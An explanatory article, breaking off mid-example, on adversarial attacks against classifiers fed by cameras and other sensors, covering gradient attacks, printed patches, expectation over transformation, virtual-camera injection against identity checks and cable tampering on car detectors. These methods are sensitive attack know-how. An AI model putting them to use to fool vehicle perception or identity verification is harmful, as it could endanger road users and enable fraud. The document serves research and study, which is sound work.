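# Adversarial attacks on classifiers that see the world through sensors

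## Classifiers, sensors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled it correctly now gives it another label, often with high confidence. Most research on the subject assumes that the attacker can edit the image file. But many classifiers in use, such as those in cars and voice assistants, get their input from a camera, a microphone, a radio receiver or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light). An attacker who has not broken into the computer can act only on the sensor or the world around it.

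### What a classifier computes

A computer stores a grayscale picture as a grid of whole numbers, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour picture is three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. A classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns one label from a fixed list. In a neural network, the function is a long series of multiplications and additions whose constants, called parameters, are set by training. The network computes a probability for every label and returns the most probable one. For a photo of a stop sign, it might give 0.94 to "stop", 0.03 to "speed limit" and the remaining 0.03 to all other labels combined.

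The loss is a number for how wrong that result is. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, which for an image $X$ and a label $y$ is

$$J(X, y) = -\log p(y \mid X).$$

If the classifier assigns the correct label a probability of 0.94, the loss is about 0.06; if that probability drops to 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over a large set of labelled pictures. Each step uses the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole gradient efficiently.

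An attacker can use the same method but hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the pixels, written $\nabla_X J$. If a pixel's entry is positive, brightening that pixel a little makes the correct label less probable.

A car needs an object detector because a road scene contains many objects, and a classifier returns only one label for the whole picture. A detector returns a list in which each item has a class, a box around the object and a confidence score between 0 and 1. According to *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), the detector first predicts a large, fixed number of boxes. It then discards those with scores below a threshold and removes near-duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes two-stage detectors such as Faster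 R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify each one, from one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which compute boxes and class scores directly.

*ShapeShifter* (2018), which presents a stop-sign attack on Faster R-CNN, points out that object detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker has to mislead the classification in multiple boxes of different scales, rather than change a single output. However, a detector can also fail by not detecting the sign at all, which is not possible for a plain classifier.

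### Small changes, large effects

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change $r$ that turns an image $x$ into one with a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. They found such changes for every network they studied and every image they tried. In one set of pictures, a network that had labelled them all correctly labelled them all "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see.

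Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial change of the same size, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On images of handwritten digits, where black and white pixels differ by 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

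Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple account of why. Consider a model that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If each of $n$ inputs shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by $\epsilon n$ times the average size of the weights. For example, a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 numbers. If every weight is 0.01 in size, shifting one number by one brightness level moves the sum by 0.01, but shifting all of them by one level, each in the direction that increases the sum, moves it by 300. Random shifts of one level would mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 2. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. It is less clear whether this is the whole explanation. The US standards institute, NIST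 (2025), lists models' reliance on image features that do not align with human perception as a possible cause.

Since any image can turn into any other if the changes are large enough, a study of adversarial examples needs a limit on size. The usual one is that no value may change by more than $\epsilon$:

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Mathematicians call this a bound in the $L_\infty$ or maximum norm. It limits how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels can change. Researchers also use the Euclidean distance or count the changed pixels (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*). All of these are imperfect proxies for whether a person would notice the change. They are also conventions for image files, and someone putting a sticker on a stop sign has no particular reason to follow them.

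### The fast method and its iterative version

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their linear argument into an attack that needs one gradient computation. It became known as the fast gradient sign method, or just the "fast" method:

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big).$$

The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every pixel value changes by the full allowance $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. In one demonstration on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the allowance matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, and the label still changed.

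One big step works only as far as the gradient at the starting point is a good guide. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, therefore took many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputed the gradient after each one:

$$X^{adv}_{0} = X, \qquad X^{adv}_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\Big\{ X^{adv}_{N} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X^{adv}_{N}, y_{true})\big) \Big\}.$$

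Clipping moves any pixel value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit and keeps all values between 0 and 255. The step size $\alpha$ is one brightness level, and for $\epsilon = 16$ the rule for choosing the number of steps gives 20.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, using the Inception v3 classifier. The fast method halved the accuracy even at the smallest values of the limit $\epsilon$, which started at 2 levels out of 255. Accuracy then fell little further until $\epsilon$ passed 32, and by 128 the changes had ruined the pictures for people too. The iterative methods found finer patterns that left the content intact and fooled the classifier more often. For their remaining experiments, the researchers kept to $\epsilon \le 16$, which people see as slight noise if they notice it at all.

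The iterative method has since become the standard yardstick, mostly under the name projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the attacker's problem as maximising the loss over a set $S$ of allowed changes:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

with $\theta$ for the parameters and $L$ for the loss. Nothing guarantees that small uphill steps reach the highest point of such a landscape. To see how much this matters, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The searches ended in many different places, but at very similar heights. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than this method. They were careful to add that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist.

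Both formulas above describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for a specific wrong label, such as "speed limit" for the stop sign. The attacker replaces the true label in the formula with the desired one and puts a minus sign before $\alpha$, so that each step lowers the loss and makes the desired label more probable. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the label that the classifier had rated least likely, because ImageNet has many similar classes and an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

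### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs a copy of the model to compute $\nabla_X J$. In a white-box attack, the attacker has this copy and knows the model's structure and parameters. NIST describes this as a very strong assumption that is mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge but can often submit inputs and observe the results. If the results include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trial and error. If they include only the final label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

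Serban and colleagues add that the system a black-box attacker queries includes any processing of the raw input before it reaches the model. This matters for sensors because an attacker may have a perfect copy of the network in a car but know very little about the camera that feeds it.

An attacker can also fool a model without querying it. Szegedy and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on separate data. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses white-box methods to build an example on their own model, the surrogate, and then uses it against the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) measured how often this works between classifiers of handwritten digits. Between neural networks trained on different parts of the data, at least 49% of the examples transferred. Transfer between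 different kinds of model varied widely. Decision trees misclassified 47% to 89% of the examples made for other kinds of model, and a neural network misclassified 1% to 38%. The same team also trained a surrogate with 800 queries and got classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to mislabel 96% and 89% of the adversarial examples.

Those figures are old, and the tests allowed large changes to the image. In the tests between neural networks, each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is tolerable for digits, where each pixel is mostly either ink or blank, but it would ruin a photograph. The figures show that adversarial examples can transfer between classifiers, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens between two modern road-sign detectors.

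### From a stop sign to a label

Every method described so far produces an array of numbers that goes straight into the model. Work on adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that the attacker could supply this array directly, until Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them. An attacker who alters a physical object, such as a stop sign, has less control over the array because lighting, viewing angle and the camera also affect it.

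The chain starts when sunlight or headlights hit the sign. The paint reflects some wavelengths more than others, so the colour of the reflected light depends on both the light source and the paint. The light crosses the air, perhaps through rain or glare, and a lens focuses it on the image sensor. The sign's size and shape in the image depend on the camera's distance and angle. A distant sign may cover only a few dozen pixels, and any pattern finer than a pixel blurs into an average.

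The image sensor is a grid of photodiodes, which turn light into electric charge. Photodiodes cannot distinguish colours, so a mosaic of tiny filters covers them. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026), which studies attacks that send energy into a sensor to falsify its output, describes the common Bayer pattern, in which each two-by-two block has one red filter, one blue and two green. Each photodiode therefore measures one colour, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring photodiodes, so two thirds of the values in the finished colour picture are estimates.

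During the exposure, each photodiode collects charge in proportion to the light until it saturates, after which more light makes no difference. According to *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026), silicon photodiodes are sensitive to wavelengths from 300 to 1100 nanometres, a range that extends well past visible light into the infrared.

The readout circuit then converts the charge to a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter turns the voltage into a whole number with a fixed number of bits. Eight bits allow 256 levels. Differences smaller than one level are lost unless they push a value into the next level. The electronics add their own noise, so even a photodiode in complete darkness gives a value above zero.

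The raw numbers would make an ugly picture, and the camera corrects them automatically. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) gives a typical order:

1. remove the dark baseline and repair defective pixels
2. adjust white balance and gain to suit the colour of the illumination
3. fill in the missing colours (demosaicing)
4. filter out noise
5. correct colour and tone, and sharpen
6. convert the colour format and compress

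Several of these steps can damage a pattern of one-level changes. Noise filtering, for instance, is meant to remove small pixel-to-pixel variations. Finally, software scales the picture to the model's input size. If the model is a classifier, something must first find the sign and crop it out, and shifting the crop a few pixels to the left changes the array that the classifier receives.

The corrections alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) treats the optics, the camera's image processor and the classifier as one function to attack, and describes perturbations optimised to fool one pipeline without fooling another, even when both contain the same classifier. In its example, one pipeline labels a black swan "plane" while the other labels it correctly.

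The chain also runs repeatedly. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give around 30 frames a second as a plausible rate for a drone's object detector, whose results go to software that tracks objects over time. At that rate, the camera on a car approaching a stop sign for three seconds produces about 90 slightly different arrays, none of them written by the attacker.

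Other sensors follow the same general outline, described in *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). A transducer converts a physical stimulus into an electrical signal, and circuits then amplify, filter and digitise it. A microphone has a membrane where the camera has a lens and photodiodes. Its output is a single series of numbers that tracks the membrane's movement, and its intended range is 20 to 20,000 hertz. A radio receiver picks up waves with an antenna, and its numbers describe the wave's strength and phase over time. A lidar sends out its own light and measures distance from either the arrival times of returning photons or the phase shift between the outgoing and returning light (*VisionSIM*, 2026), so the model receives distances instead of colours.

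## What direct access gives an attacker and what a sensor takes away

Direct input access, the ability to set the exact numbers a model receives, consists of five powers. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign has to work through the physical channel, which is everything from printing the sticker to preprocessing the picture. The channel takes away some of the five powers much more completely than others.

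### Five powers

Most obviously, an attacker with direct access can set every input value exactly. The fast method makes a separate choice for each of the 30,000 numbers in a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels. A printed pattern leaves far fewer choices, because a printer cannot reproduce every colour and a camera cannot resolve every dot. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) calculates how much detail is lost when a drone photographs patterns on vehicle roofs. In its example, the pattern is 2 metres wide with 256 cells along each side, and one pixel of the drone's picture covers 5.6 centimetres. Each pixel therefore averages a block of about seven by seven cells, which reduces the 65,536 colours the designer chose to about 1,300 in the picture.

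The limited range of inks weakened the attack less. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to see which ones their printer could reproduce, then restricted the pattern to those. In simulation, this pattern worked better than one built from evenly spaced digital colours against three of six models of one type, but worse against several others.

An attacker with direct access also sees the clean input before changing it. The fast method computes its gradient for one particular picture, and nobody knows in advance exactly what picture a car's camera will take of a stop sign. Photographing the sign beforehand helps, but even under the same conditions, a second photograph will not have identical pixel values. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, photographed unchanging laboratory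 scenes with three cameras at intervals of 30 seconds. On average, 78% of the pixels differed from one picture to the next. That count includes pixels that differed by a single brightness level, so many of the differences may be trivial, but the largest difference in each pair averaged 75 levels out of 255.

Direct access also gives an attacker control of the whole input. In the earlier example of a model that computes a weighted sum, shifting all 30,000 numbers by one level moved the sum by 300. A sticker that fills 2% of the picture covers only 600 numbers, and shifting those by one level moves the sum by 6. To move it by 300, the attacker has to shift each of them by 50 levels, which people will see. According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which deals with traffic signs, physical attacks typically need much larger changes anyway, to overcome the limits of the camera and variations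 in shape and light. An attacker can still control nearly every pixel through a camera by holding a printed page close enough to fill its view.

With direct access, the attacker's change also reaches the classifier unaltered, whereas printing can weaken it. Biton and colleagues designed patches, which are confined patterns that may differ strongly from what they cover, to lower two detectors' confidence in five objects, including a car and a stop sign. The average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted into the image file, and 0.90 with the same patches printed on an industrial printer and stuck on the objects. *TRAP* (2026), which uses patches against robot-control models, likewise reports that a patch optimised only on the computer generally fails once printed. In its remedy, the attacker prints a board of reference colours, photographs it, trains a small network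 to predict how each colour will look once printed and photographed, and optimises the patch using the predicted colours.

Finally, an attacker with direct access can run the model and adjust the input thousands of times. Someone who has put up a sticker cannot edit it, and usually does not learn how a passing car's software classified it. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing AI systems on physical-world tasks, applies similar limits. The attacker prepares each case once, without querying the target, and gets a single attempt, but can still rehearse with their own camera and model. Biton and colleagues replaced the sticker with a projector. It casts a patch on the object, a camera photographs the result, and the software repeatedly improves the patch using new photographs, so the optimisation takes the channel's distortions into account. In one demonstration, a detector's confidence that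 it saw a cup stayed at 1.0 with a printed patch, but the detector missed the cup entirely with the projected one. The method needs a line of sight, a stationary object and a suitable surface.

### Two different goals

With direct access, the attacker starts from an image $x$ with true label $y$ and looks for an array nearby that the classifier $f$ gets wrong:

$$\text{find } x' \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y.$$

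The physical attacker chooses an act $a$ from the set $A$ of acts that they can carry out:

$$\text{choose } a \in A \quad \text{so that} \quad \Pr_{c \sim D}\big[\, f(S(w, a, c)) \ne y \,\big] \ \text{is high}.$$

Here $w$ is the world in front of the sensor, and $c$ stands for conditions the attacker does not control, such as distance, angle, weather and camera settings. $D$ describes how often each combination of conditions occurs. $S$ is the physical channel, which turns $w$, the attacker's act $a$ and $c$ into an array. Direct access is the special case in which the act is the array itself, so $S(w, a, c) = a$.

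In the first problem, an attack either succeeds or fails on one array, while in the second it succeeds with a probability that depends on $D$. A sticker might fool the classifier in 95% of pictures taken from two metres away in daylight and in almost none taken from a moving car at dusk, so a success rate means little without the conditions it was measured under. *AdvScene* (2026) criticises most studies of physical attacks for reporting only a few conditions, such as a handful of viewpoints or distances.

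A physical attacker cannot produce many of the arrays that would fool $f$. For example, no sticker produces a picture in which every second pixel is exactly one level brighter. The attacker also has to search for $a$ without knowing $S$ exactly, usually by optimising the average result over many simulated conditions (expectation over transformation, or EOT). However, the limit $\epsilon$ no longer applies, so $A$ may include large, conspicuous stickers.

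### Hard cases

Some attackers face no sensor and still can't set the classifier's input directly. Someone who submits a malicious Android app controls every bit of the file, but the classifier may not work on the bits. DREBIN, a malware classifier, receives a list of ones and zeros that records which components an app contains, such as permissions and web addresses. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real programs the problem space and the set of such lists the feature space. An attacker can calculate the best change $\delta$ to the list $x$, but has no formula for turning the new list back into a working program. Adding code to switch on one entry may require further code, which switches on other entries. The classifier then receives $x + \delta + \eta$ instead of $x + \delta$, where $\eta$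 stands for these extra entries, which the paper calls side-effect features.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove when such an attack can exist. Some change to the list of features must fool the classifier, and this is enough if the attacker can also change any entry by any amount. Someone editing the pixels of an image file can do that, but someone modifying a program usually can't. The program must still do its job and look plausible to an analyst, and the changes must survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code. Someone making a sticker faces similar constraints. Despite the constraints on programs, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded the malware classifier DREBIN, using full knowledge of the classifier and code transplanted from harmless apps. This took a few minutes per app on average.

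With spam, there may not even be a clean input. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask who chooses the attacker's starting point. A spammer who has to deliver one particular message must disguise it, but one who is content with any sales pitch can write a new one from scratch, so there is no original $x$ that $x'$ has to stay close to.

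Someone who uploads a photo to a social network can see the clean image and edit every pixel, but the network processes the file before any classifier receives it. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that recompression often restored the correct label after the fast method had made small changes, but not after larger ones. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) describes attacks that account for compression by approximating it with a differentiable function, placing that function in front of the model and computing the gradient through both. It also notes that networks alter photos in other ways, which the attacker would have to imitate too.

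Gilmer and colleagues mention that some people who stream boxing matches illegally add a sensor themselves, by filming a television screen. They do this because the changes it makes to the video help it get past automatic copyright filters. Viewers accept the poor picture because they only want to follow the fight.

Online identity checks fall between direct access and access only through a sensor, because the camera is in a phone or laptop that belongs to the person being checked. In a presentation attack, an impostor holds up a photo or wears a mask in front of the camera. In an injection attack, the impostor instead runs a virtual camera, a program that other software recognizes as a camera, and uses it to supply a prepared video or a live face swap. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define injection as inserting forged or modified media between the capture point and the component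 that makes the comparison. They require identity services to use technical controls to increase confidence that the media came from a genuine sensor.

With a virtual camera, an impostor regains nearly all the control that the sensor took away. They can prepare each frame at home and edit every pixel. Impostors typically use this control to show a convincing face, but they could send an adversarial example the same way.

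In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) tried to detect virtual camera programs without analysing the picture. Their software requests changes to the camera's resolution and frame rate, then records what the camera reports, what it delivers and how long it takes. A physical camera typically responds more slowly because its hardware has to adjust. The researchers trained and tested their models on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. With the threshold set to miss 10% of virtual cameras, the system rejected 14.6% of genuine users. With it set to miss 1%, the system rejected 68.3%. More training data improved the results, but on these figures the check cannot establish by itself that the video comes from a real camera. The researchers recommend it as one layer among several.

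The attacker can also alter images as they travel from a real camera to the computer. In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) used a device on the connecting cable to add a perturbation to each frame. The device changes pixel values directly, so the viewing angle does not distort the perturbation. The attacker does not need to break into the operating system but does need physical access to the cable. Wu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector.

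In the simpler version of this attack, the device adds the same perturbation to every frame, so it doesn't need to see the clean input. Wu and colleagues computed such a perturbation from simulated drives on a single map. With it, the detector output an average of 346 boxes per frame on that map and between 25 and 100 on six others. The more demanding version computes a new perturbation for each frame. It ran at 12.44 frames a second, faster than the 10 frames a second of a well-known driving dataset, but it ran on a powerful graphics card rather than the small device in the cable.

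### "No direct access, therefore safe"

The argument that a sensor makes a classifier safe from adversarial examples needs three premises:

1. The attacker acts only on the world in front of the sensor.
2. From there, the attacker cannot set the model's input values exactly.
3. An adversarial example stops working when its values do not arrive exactly.

Virtual cameras and tapped cables show that the first premise can be false even where a real sensor is present. Measurements of printed patches confirm the second. The third is a factual claim about adversarial examples, which Kurakin and colleagues tested in 2016.

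The researchers printed clean and adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs in pairs on an office printer, then photographed the pages with a phone. They pointed the phone roughly straight at the page in normal indoor light, without carefully controlling the angle or distance. QR codes in the corners of each page let software straighten the photo and crop out the individual images. The researchers then fed these images to Inception v3, the classifier they had used to design the adversarial changes. They did not adapt the adversarial images for printing.

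For each attack method and each limit $\epsilon$, the researchers tested 102 random images (the average case) and 102 selected images (the prefiltered case). The random sample includes images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and attacks that fail even when the classifier reads the image file directly. For the prefiltered case, the researchers kept only images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when adversarial, with a probability of at least 0.8 for its top answer. This case represents an attacker who can choose which images to print after testing them on a computer.

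The destruction rate is the share of working adversarial examples that the classifier labels correctly again after a transformation $T$, in this case printing and photographing. Let $C(X, y)$ be 1 if the classifier gives image $X$ the label $y$, and 0 otherwise. Then for $n$ images,

$$d = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\,\big(1 - C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\big)\, C(T(X^k_{adv}), y^k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\,\big(1 - C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\big)}.$$

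The denominator counts the images that the classifier got right when clean and wrong when adversarial. The numerator counts how many of those it got right again in the photo. In the prefiltered case, every image meets the denominator's condition, so $d$ is the fraction of usable photos that the classifier labelled correctly. For the fast method at $\epsilon = 16$, the published percentages correspond to 5 of 99 photos, so $d = 5/99 = 5.1\%$. For the least-likely-class method, the targeted version of the iterative attack, they correspond to 84 of 96, or 87.5%.

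| Method | $\epsilon$ | Clean photos correct (average case) | Adversarial photos correct (average case) | Destruction rate (average case) | Destruction rate (prefiltered case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Fast | 2 | 65.7% | 54.5% | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 70.7% | 62.6% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
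| Least-likely class | 16 | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least-likely class | 2 | 71.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

### Why the subtler attack survives worse

On image files, the ranking is reversed, and the least-likely-class method, the weakest attack on printed images, is the strongest. At $\epsilon = 16$, the classifier still labelled 36% of the randomly chosen images correctly after the fast method, but only 1% after the least-likely-class method.

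Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. For example, suppose an attack adds 16 levels to one pixel, subtracts 16 from the next, and so on. A blur that averages each pixel with its neighbour cancels the pattern. If the sign changes only every eight pixels, the same blur leaves most of the pattern intact.

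Experiments with simulated transformations on 1,000 images fit this explanation. Changes in brightness and contrast affect all pixels alike and largely preserve a pattern. They destroyed fewer than 5% of the examples from the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% of those from the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression did much more damage, destroying up to 80% or 90% of the examples from the iterative methods.

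To the researchers' surprise, prefiltering lowered the destruction rate for the fast method but raised it for both iterative ones. Apparently, the iterative methods often reach high confidence through fine adjustments that a camera does not preserve. An attacker who picks the examples that work best as files may therefore pick the wrong ones to print.

### Why clean photos are needed

Photographing a printed page makes the classifier mislabel some clean pictures too, so the attack accounts only for the difference between the error rates on adversarial and clean photos. With the fast method at $\epsilon = 16$ in the average case, the classifier got 63.6% of the adversarial photos and 20.2% of the clean photos wrong, a difference of about 43 percentage points. With the least-likely-class method at $\epsilon = 2$, it got 31.4% of the adversarial photos and 28.4% of the clean photos wrong. With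 only about 100 images, that three-point difference could easily be chance.

The destruction rate does not correct for this, since it counts any wrong label as a surviving attack, even if poor photo quality caused the error. As decomposition.al's *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"* points out, Kurakin and colleagues also do not say whether the surviving images kept the wrong label they had before printing, which matters for targeted attacks.

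Tests of patches also need a control, because an ordinary sticker can confuse a detector too. Shrestha and colleagues compared each of their patterns with a control of the same size and found that much of the patterns' apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof.

### How far the result reaches

The third premise is not true in general. Many adversarial examples still worked after being printed and photographed with a phone, although nobody had designed them to, and Kurakin and colleagues regard these success rates as a lower bound for attackers who take the camera into account. The premise does describe the most delicate attacks fairly well, since seven out of eight prefiltered least-likely-class examples failed at $\epsilon = 16$.

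The experiment's setup also favored the attacker. The software cropped each print exactly, so the attacker controlled the whole input. Kurakin and colleagues had the clean picture from the start and full access to the model. They showed that some of their prints fooled a phone app that used a different model, but they gave no success rate.

More recent results with printed patterns are mixed. Unlike Biton and colleagues, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches remained effective after being printed and photographed, and in real scenes. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from their printed patterns, but their data are compatible with a success rate of up to 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test could not show whether printing had weakened the attack. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered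 Embodied Agents* (2026) surveys 58 attacks on robots and similar systems, half of which begin with a distorted observation or sensor signal. It concludes that real-world testing of such attacks is still weaker than digital testing.

Kurakin and colleagues also used only flat prints, photographed from almost straight ahead. A driver's view of a stop sign changes constantly, and in 2017 other researchers argued that these changes alone would protect cars from adversarial signs.

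## Making an object that fools a model from many views

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that Kurakin and colleagues had ignored movement. A pattern that fools a model from one distance and angle may fail from another.

In one experiment, researchers used three methods to make adversarial versions of 100 stop-sign photos against a YOLO detector. They allowed large changes, up to 51 brightness levels out of 255 for the fast method. They then printed the signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The prints were much smaller than real signs, so these distances correspond to several metres on a road.

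| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast method | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| Szegedy and colleagues' method | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

At half a metre, the iterative method more than halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, the detector found adversarial and clean signs at similarly low rates. The published destruction rates match those calculated using only the signs whose clean prints the detector found at the same distance, so the last column is based on only 28 signs.

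Lu and colleagues attributed the failure to the patterns being too fine for a camera to resolve from further away. The patterns they had made against a traffic-sign classifier were coarser, and one type worked better from 1.5 metres than from 0.5. So distance doesn't always weaken a pattern, and each pattern has a distance at which it works best.

The researchers also stuck large prints on a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely got the sign wrong. It once reported a sports ball for two frames, which the team attributed to ordinary error. They concluded that a car that took a majority vote over recent frames would usually recognise the sign.

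The existing attacks failed in the experiments, but all three methods had optimised each pattern for a single picture. The team also admitted that their attack on the detector was inefficient because it also altered irrelevant outputs such as box coordinates. They left open whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions, and wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity if no one could.

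### Optimising for the average view

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that such objects exist. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimises one pattern for its average effect over many simulated pictures. Let $x$ be the original pattern, $x'$ the altered one and $y^*$ the label the attacker wants. A transformation $t$, drawn at random from a distribution $T$, turns the pattern into a picture. The attacker solves

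$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^* \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda \,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \big\rVert_2\Big].$$

The first term rewards patterns that make the desired label probable, and the second penalises visible changes. The penalty compares the finished images in LAB, a colour space where the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. It therefore measures the change a viewer would see from each viewpoint. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attack less visible but weaker.

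In the notation of the previous section, EOT replaces the physical channel $S$ with a simulator and the distribution $D$ with the attacker's own guess at the conditions. The optimisation repeats five steps:

1. Sample a set of conditions, such as rotation, distance, brightness and camera noise.
2. Render the object with the current pattern under each of them.
3. Run the classifier on each picture and compute how a small change to each part of the pattern would affect the objective.
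4. Average these gradients over the pictures.
5. Move the pattern a small step in the averaged direction and return any impossible colour values to the valid range.

Step 3 requires a gradient through the renderer as well as the classifier. This is simple for a fixed pose and fixed lighting, because each pixel is a weighted mix of pattern pixels plus a constant. The picture is then $Mx' + b$ for some matrix $M$ and vector $b$. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the picture, then $M^\top g$ is the gradient with respect to the pattern. Parts of the pattern on the far side of the object don't affect the picture, so their gradient is zero. Computing $M$ and $b$ for a new pose takes time, so Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 pictures per step and reused up to 80% of the poses from one step to the next.

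"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" first tests its method on flat images. It assigns a random wrong label to each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, then optimises the picture so that Inception v3 gives that label under rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, changes in size and brightness, shifts and noise. It then tests each result on 1,000 newly sampled views. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of them.

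The simulated 3D test used ten objects, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 target labels each, making 200 patterns in total. The objects could face any direction. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of views, but some patterns did much worse.

Finally, they added simulated printing errors and stronger lighting changes to $T$ and had two objects 3D-printed in colour. They took 100 photos of each from different positions.

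| Printed object | Target label | Photos with target label | Photos with another wrong label | Photos with correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised prints without the adversarial pattern every time, so poor print quality does not explain the errors. Many of the other wrong labels were close in meaning to the target label. For the turtle, the next most common were "revolver" and "holster".

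These results address the objection about angle better than the one about distance. The objects could turn freely, but the simulated camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. A high average success rate also doesn't guarantee that an attack would fool a car that takes a majority vote across frames. If most of the attack's failures fall within one range of distances, the car may classify many frames in a row correctly there.

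### Why more views need a larger change

A small example shows what it costs to fool a model from several views. Suppose that an object has just two adjustable values, and the attacker changes them by $d = (d_1, d_2)$. The classifier gives the right label as long as $0.9 + w \cdot d$ is positive. The weights $w$ differ between views because each view shows the object differently:

- View A has $w = (3, -2)$, so the score is $0.9 + 3d_1 - 2d_2$.
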